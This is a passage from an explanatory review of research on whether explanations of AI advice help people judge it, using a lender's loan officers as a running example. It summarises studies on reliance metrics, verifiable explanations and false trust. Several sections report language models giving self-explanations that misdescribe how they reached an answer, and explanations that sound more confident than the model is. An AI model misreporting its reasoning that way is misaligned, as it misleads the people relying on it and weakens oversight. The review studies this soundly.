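With the explanations, the reader accepts far more of the wrong advice, and the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice has halved. Accuracy still rises by three points, which makes the explanations appear to work, but it rises only because most of the advice was right. Following all of the advice would have given 80 correct decisions.

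If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the reader accepts a share $r$ of the right advice and $w$ of the wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

With an AI that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 65% to 57.5%. Accuracy is the same in both columns when the AI is right about 71% of the time.

The acceptance gap has a flaw of its own, because it has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general tendency to accept. The usual formulas are

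$$d'=z(r)-z(w),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(r)+z(w)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a more negative $c$ means a stronger tendency to accept. In the example, $d'$ falls from 0.84 to 0.61 and $c$ moves from −0.42 to −0.98, so the reader has become both less discerning and more compliant. According to *Beyond AI advice*, accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

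How often people agree with the AI is no better a measure than how often they decide correctly. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts its advice seven times. If the person accepts all seven pieces of right advice, all ten decisions are correct, but if they accept all three pieces of wrong advice and only four of the right ones, four decisions are correct. Someone who accepted 70% of the advice at random would average 58% accuracy.

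### What counts as appropriate

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten studies compared the advice only with the final decision, so an officer who had already decided to refuse an applicant would get credit for accepting correct advice to refuse, even though the advice changed nothing.

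Another ten studies used a method that starts from the person's initial answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists who were reluctant to change their answers, for example, had low relative AI reliance and high relative self-reliance. The remaining two studies examined whether the AI's influence had improved or worsened the decision.

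To measure whether people switch their answer after seeing advice, researchers have to collect an answer before showing it, and 20 of the 22 studies did so. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions the advice is there from the start, and that people may stick to an answer they have already given. A lender whose officers see the score as soon as they open a file should also show it from the start when testing them, even though the test then can't show who changed their mind.

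Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose an AI gives the same advice about two loan applicants with identical records, and one repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the advice was "appropriate" for one applicant but not the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's.

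Some defaults are unpredictable, which is a good reason not to blame an officer for one bad loan. Luck matters less over hundreds of cases, so the rates at which officers accept right advice and reject wrong advice remain useful for comparing one explanation with another. But nobody should expect officers to reject all the wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. It then separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

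### Explanations often raise acceptance of all advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped in these experiments. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. The explanations could have improved people's accuracy there simply by persuading them to agree with the AI.

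Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, but those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

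For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure made people agree with its unsure advice less often, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

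*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a much newer AI, the language model GPT-5.1. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, and some saw short written explanations.

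| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.1 points when they saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. The combined gain was only just significant on a one-sided test. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, down from 40.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. All four groups did worse than the AI alone.

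Splitting the advice by source raised people's acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered their rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

The whole effect came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. For these, showing the verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. A loan officer might be similarly reassured by a chart in which every bar points towards refusal.

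### An experiment in which explanations helped with wrong advice

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got opposite results from two kinds of puzzle. The participants were science and engineering students paid for each correct answer.

In the visual puzzles, a group of 27 people chose the picture that completed a pattern, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence stayed about the same. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

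In a separate study of 100 people, those who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. With 20 people in each group, the differences in correction rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

Another 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each, with an AI that was right on six.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Correct answers |
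|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations were better at both accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice, and were the only group to beat its 60% accuracy. This is consistent with appropriate reliance, although they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

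"Corrected" is stricter than "rejected" here. The questions had several options, so a student could reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Fok and Weld show how much this can matter with two imaginary people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can tell perfectly when it is. One is right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%, so they end up with

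$$0.1+0.9\times0.8=82\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.1+0.9\times0.5=55\%$$

Both rely on the AI equally well, but one is much better at the task. Explanations may likewise have improved the LSAT students' reasoning about the question as well as their judgement of the advice.

These results are tentative because each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, so one set may be a copying error. The study used different AI models for the two kinds of puzzle, so the type of puzzle may not explain the difference in results. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both consist of words. A reader can check each step of the argument against the text of the question, which is harder with a sentence about shapes.

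### Do explanations help only when they make checking easier?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the reader verify the answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a maze has a way out. If the output is only "yes", they have to solve the maze themselves or trust the answer. If the output also includes the route, they can check whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations in experiments do not work like this. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain this praise, and the AI may have relied on it, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will agree with the AI.

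Faithfulness therefore matters less for a single decision than one might expect. A route through the maze proves that there is a way out, even if the AI found its answer differently and drew the route afterwards. By contrast, the loan applicant's contributions of −15, −8 and +4 are completely faithful but do not show whether refusing her is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise distinguishes explanations that help people predict a model from those that help them judge its answers. For example, an officer can predict every refusal by adding up the contributions without catching any mistakes.

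Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's advice in five, and in all five, people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed to it. But Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results when they made these judgements. One of the five, on the trivia game Quizbowl, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study among those where the AI alone did better than people using it.

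Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea directly in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall. The researchers varied how hard it was to solve the maze and to check the route:

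- **Harder mazes:** Highlighting the route made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones. Small mazes were easy to solve without help.
- **Harder explanations:** Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers, probably because following them took so much effort.
- **Obvious mistakes:** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
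- **Higher pay:** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results suggest that people often accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than seems worthwhile, not because explanations inevitably mislead them. However, every wrong answer in the experiments had a visible flaw. A chart of how each factor contributed to a loan prediction has no such flaw to find, since it looks equally tidy whether the borrower later repays or defaults.

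An explanation that is quick to read doesn't always make the answer easy to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them work fast but made them less likely to notice errors.

Readers can also sometimes tell that the AI's reasoning is wrong without being able to tell whether its answer is. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but there may be another way out. A diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung is suspect, but the patient may still have cancer. A reader who spots the bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch, and may wrongly reject a correct answer.

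### What a person needs in order to check advice

Checking AI advice usually takes knowledge of the task rather than of AI. To check a route through a maze, for example, users only need to know that it cannot cross a wall. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem-solving, which found that one member can convince the others of a right answer under four conditions. The group must share a language or a system such as algebra, and must have enough information to reach the answer. The members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution. The member who solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

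In lending, the main obstacle is a lack of information. An experienced officer can recognize a default, but nothing in the file proves whether the applicant will default, so the officer can only check the facts behind the score. The lender could make this easier by linking each contribution to its records, so that clicking on −8 shows the five loans with their dates and lenders. The officer might then find that three of the loans belong to somebody else, and correcting the record would raise the applicant's score to 42.

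Such a check needs little numeracy, but the officer has to make the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to affect how much explanations helped in the hardest mazes, but found no evidence that it did. An exploratory analysis suggested that it might matter in the medium ones. Their result for pay suggests that a more practical step is to give officers time to check and credit for the mistakes they find.

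### Testing the loan officers

To measure both rates, the lender needs past applications for which it knows the right decision, including enough that the model got wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 applications will contain about 20 mistakes. A rejection rate of 50% on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the lender could easily miss a drop to 35%. With 100 mistakes the margin is about 10 points, but collecting them takes about 500 applications.

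The lender could save time by choosing test cases so that the model's advice is wrong in half of them, then using the accuracy formula with $a=0.8$. But officers might notice how often the model was wrong and become more suspicious than they are at work. The lender can avoid this by keeping the usual mix of right and wrong advice and dividing the 500 applications among many officers. It should also calculate the rates separately for salaried and self-employed applicants, since an officer who rejects wrong advice about one group may accept nearly all of it about the other.

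## When a language model explains itself in prose

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application. It recommends refusing the applicant and explains that her five open loans suggest she is already overstretched. She can read this without knowing what −8 is compared with or how to read a curve, but to judge it she has to know whether five loans really are a sign of trouble and whether they are why the model recommended a refusal. When a chart confuses her, she can tell that she is missing something, but she may not notice this when the explanation is a clear sentence.

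### A justification, a report or the reasoning itself

An explanation in prose can be any of three things, and each needs a different check.

- **A justification** argues that the answer is right. We check it against the world, by asking whether the applicant has five loans and whether people with five loans default more often.
- **A report of the computation** describes what led the model to its answer. We check it against the model, for example by changing five loans to two and seeing whether the recommendation changes.
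- **Written reasoning**, also called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is text the model generates before its answer. It can influence the answer, because the model generates each word from the text so far. But the calculations behind each word do not appear in the text, so the trace may omit whatever decided the matter.

An explanation can give a good reason for a decision but misreport how the decision was made. "You have no rental history" would do this if the tenant's postcode had decided the matter. If a lender's model also relied on the postcode but cited the applicant's five loans, an officer who treats the explanation as an argument may still be right to agree with it. But if the applicant treats it as a report of what decided the outcome and closes three loans, the model will still recommend refusal.

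Readers often can't tell whether the text they see is a model's actual reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the traces instead.

### How faithful self-explanations are

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

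Each model answered a question with two options, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The observers were five other language models. They predicted how the first model would answer a second question that differed in at most two facts, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers divided the improvement in the observers' accuracy $A$ by the largest improvement possible:

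$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the observers were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped observers predict the models' behavior but left most of their mistakes uncorrected. Some of those mistakes were unavoidable, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the model's explanations.

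Depending on the model, about 6–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle could reasonably justify the first answer, but it does not describe how the model decides such cases. The model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. The average gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for questions about diabetes.

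Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the gain did not depend on this knowledge, since a model with no access to the original computation could explain the answer almost as usefully.

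*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit these explanations, partly because both answers and explanations vary from one run to the next. It cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a more direct test, asking models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change and then checking whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that explanations became more faithful with size among the Qwen 3 models, but saw no clear trend among proprietary ones.

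Faithfulness results also depend on the test used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, describes training three models to produce reasoning traces that did better on one of six faithfulness tests. Some tests altered the question or the trace, while others removed knowledge stated in the trace from the model. Training on a test that altered text did not usually improve results on the others. If a supplier claims that its explanations are faithful, a lender should therefore ask which test it used. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, the most relevant test is to make the change and run the model again.

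### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct, based on its explanations. Each person judged a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

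The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence (the probability a model assigned to its answer), which participants could not see. They used the *expected calibration error* to measure how far each was from the truth. It is calculated in the same way as the average gap for salaried and self-employed applicants, but groups cases by confidence instead of by job.

People's errors were much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

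People were also worse than the models at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the models were more confident in the correct one about 75–78% of the time. People were more confident in the correct one 59–60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and a typical short one had 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest.

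The researchers offer two hypotheses about why models write overconfident explanations. The first is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed text. The second is that once a model has given an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer. This would help explain why a justification can sound certain even when the model assigned its answer a low probability.

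### An experiment on false trust

Palod and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of explanation lead people to believe wrong answers they cannot check. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but probably could not solve the problems.

Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

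- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 generated before answering.
- **Summary:** a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o mini.
- **Argument for:** a case for the answer, written afterwards by DeepSeek V3.
- **Arguments for and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also by DeepSeek V3.

*False trust* is the share of answers a person believed that were in fact wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people accept a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, then

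$$\text{false trust}=\frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r+(1-a)\,w}$$

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

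Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 21.0 points with the trace, 20.8 with two-sided arguments, and 6.2 with the answer alone. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

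The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers only from 54.2% to 58.0%. Each condition included 100 judgements of wrong answers, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and even the difference between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

The trace and the two-sided arguments led to equally accurate judgements only because half the answers were wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be

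$$0.8\times75.0+0.2\times46.0=69.2\%$$

with the trace and

$$0.8\times67.7+0.2\times53.1=64.8\%$$

with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments would still be preferable if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The study's clearest finding may be that readers mistake a justification of an answer for a description of the model's reasoning. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not describe what R1 did.

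People also treated a helpful trace as a sign that the answer was correct. They believed the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Their judgements were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). A confusing trace may be a useful warning, since most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

### When readers can open the evidence

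In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could check the verdict by opening the two documents the model had based it on. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

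One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. A control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. But explanations did reduce how much people read. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

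For each decision, participants also marked what they had based it on. They chose the evidence 67.8% of the time and the explanation 51.8%. Trust in the system correlated positively with how often participants used the explanations (0.26) and negatively with how often they used the evidence (−0.29). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this study as a chapter, describes the result in terms of self-reported reliance. But most of the questionnaire was about trust, with statements such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest".

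Both correlations are fairly weak, and neither shows what caused what. Distrust may lead people to look at the evidence, as it did for one participant who "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Finding mistakes in the evidence may also reduce trust, since participants filled in the questionnaire after judging all eight claims.

Warren and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in the system and how often they used its verdicts, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups' averages are too similar for both results to be right, so one probably has the wrong sign.

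### Whether knowledge protected readers

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve each problem before showing them the AI's answer. Participants' judgements were correct more often when they said they did, as the table shows.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
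| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. Two-sided arguments and traces may have made them doubt what they knew. The other participants did better with any kind of explanation than with none. These comparisons are rough, because they split each condition's 200 judgements three ways.

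General expertise did not help people as much. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. Those who expected to get more than half right were hardly better than the others at telling GPT-3.5's correct answers from its wrong ones (60.0% against 57.9%), and the two groups had almost the same calibration error. Someone who feels confident in physics may still be unable to check a particular answer about colliding carts. These were also self-ratings, which have the same weaknesses here as in the studies of charts. In Warren and colleagues' study, having seen a claim before made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

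Whether experience with AI helps is unknown. Palod and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI tools and whether they had prepared for similar exams, but did not break down the results by either answer. The other two studies don't report results by AI experience either. None of the three studies recruited professionals to judge answers in their own field, so the lender cannot infer from these studies how its loan officers would do.

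### Sources, stated uncertainty and arguments on both sides

Of these aids, only sources let readers compare an answer with something outside the model, but readers have to open them. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants followed at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Participants were still less likely to accept wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The links may have worked partly because they looked credible. The researchers had also made sure that the links led to accurate information, whereas outside an experiment a language model may cite a source that does not exist.

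Putting the documents on the same screen seems to help. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. But everyone had access to the documents, so the study cannot show how much they improved decisions. Opening them also didn't guarantee careful reading. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

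A statement of uncertainty takes much less effort to use. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers were no more accurate, because they did not know enough to correct an answer they doubted. When people changed a model's answer on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

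Stated uncertainty also misleads people if it does not match the model's record. Warren and colleagues made half the verdicts wrong at both high and low certainty, so the percentage did not indicate which verdicts were right. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A lender should therefore check past cases before showing loan officers a language model's certainty. The number is worth showing if about 90% of the recommendations marked "90% certain" turned out to be right.

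Arguments for and against an answer may suit readers who have neither documents nor the knowledge to solve the problem. In the false-trust study, the people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But a language model can also write objections to a correct answer. When R1 solved one integral correctly, the reasons against its answer were only mistakes that someone might have made, such as mishandling a substitution, so they gave readers a reason to hesitate but no specific error to check.

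In lending, an objection could be more useful if it pointed to a record. An officer who reads "Three of the five loans may belong to someone with a similar name" knows which documents to open, whereas one who reads "The applicant may be less overstretched than she looks" has little idea what to check.

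## Correcting misreadings: disclosure, training and tailoring

A reader who has misread an explanation may keep the mistake even after seeing a better explanation. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people, who guessed at things that the explanations of a credit score did not show. The researchers tried two ways of correcting those guesses, but neither worked reliably, so they designed a third and tested it on 316 people.

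### Why the interviewees kept their mistakes

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation *leaky* when readers can't interpret it correctly without knowing something it hides. They took the term from software, where an abstraction "leaks" if programmers have to understand the details it was supposed to hide.

Whether a user needs to know how an explanation method works depends on her question. The applicant can tell from the −8 beside her five loans whether they helped or hurt. To work out what a sixth loan would do, she needs to know how SHAP works. The chart does not show this, so she makes up her own rule.

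After the interviewees had studied the attribution, the counterfactual and the ICE curves one at a time, the researchers put all three on one screen. Together they answered every question, but people tended to use the explanation they found most intuitive for everything. One person had used the ICE curves to rank the inputs by importance, which the curves do not show. The attribution seemed to match this ranking, so the person concluded that the curves did show importance. Another could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution and relied on the curves alone.

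The interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One read about feature attributions and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another saw an attribution but insisted on ranking the inputs by the curves, because the curves also showed the effects of changes. The chatbot had given them the right information but had not pointed out what was wrong with their earlier readings.

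### How refutation works

Teachers have the same problem with misconceptions in science. A student can learn a correct fact and still keep the false belief. To address this, a *refutation text* states the false belief, explains why it is false and gives the correct alternative. According to the research that Xuan and colleagues draw on, people revise a belief more readily when they think of the old and new ideas together. Telling people that they are wrong is more effective when the reason is also explained.

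The researchers' second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, applies this method. A language model, GPT-5.1, identifies what the user wants to know and compares it with a written description of the on-screen chart. The description covers the chart's purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it does not support. If the question needs a different chart, the chatbot explains why and displays that chart. Ordinary software computes the charts, so the language model cannot invent the numbers.

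Suppose the applicant looks at her −8 and asks whether closing some loans would help. A refutation could read: "The −8 compares your five loans with the average applicant. It does not show what would happen if you closed some. This curve shows that with two loans, you would have scored 42."

### The trial with 316 people

Each participant saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another used a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits but did not offer a second explanation, and a third used the full version. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then took the ten-question test described earlier, without help. The table shows how often people chose "cannot tell from this explanation" on the six questions where that was the right answer.

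| Help received | Attributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits disclosed | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits disclosed and second explanation shown | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have raised accuracy on these questions but lowered it on the four that could be answered from the explanation. For attributions, accuracy on those four instead rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with disclosure and to 80.4% with the full chatbot. For ICE curves, it rose by 13.4 points with the full chatbot.

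Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The 28.7% is lower than the roughly 37% implied by the same group's overall accuracy of 49.3%, and the 65.7% is lower than the 73% implied by an overall accuracy of 76.0%. The full chatbot's benefit is about 36 or 37 points with either set of figures.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation helped by providing a contrast. Someone who can answer the question from a curve can also see what the attribution lacked. Disclosure alone leaves the question unanswered. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who received only disclosure rated the attributions as less detailed, while those who also saw a second explanation did not.

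The comparison with no chatbot probably overstates the benefit. The chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, and their instructions told them to look for what the explanation could and could not show, which is a strong hint before a test in which "cannot tell" is usually right. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. In that comparison, the second explanation added 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 for ICE curves.

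Nobody in the trial received a second explanation without the disclosure, so the evidence that people need both comes partly from nine interviews. Most participants knew little about AI, and all judged credit scores. They took the test right after practising, so we do not know whether they would have remembered the limits a month later. Even with the full chatbot, they missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer. The chatbot also chose the right tool for only 83 of the 100 questions the researchers checked.

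A printed letter cannot answer questions, and Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit in advance, because readers would have to work out which ones matter. The lender can instead correct the most common misreading among its trial readers. The questions people asked the chatbots suggest where to start. About three-quarters of them went beyond what the explanation showed. Of these, people given attributions most often asked what the applicant should change, and people given ICE curves most often asked which inputs mattered most. A letter that lists −15, −8 and +4 should therefore state that these numbers do not show what to change, and then give the counterfactual.

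### Telling people that the model has limits

Someone can understand a chart and still trust a model that is often wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about the model itself helps. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a heatmap. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

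Participants first read one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples. Three others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest also warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance. Compared with the shortest introduction, the warning made a significant difference to trust in individual predictions on three of the six measures, and to estimates of accuracy on four. It had no reliable effect on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not tell them which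 predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introduction did. Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the introductions added about 3%. But the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so someone who rated every prediction 70 would have been well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without noticing how accurate the AI was. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study gives little reason to expect much from a general warning, but it does not show that people learn from experience either.

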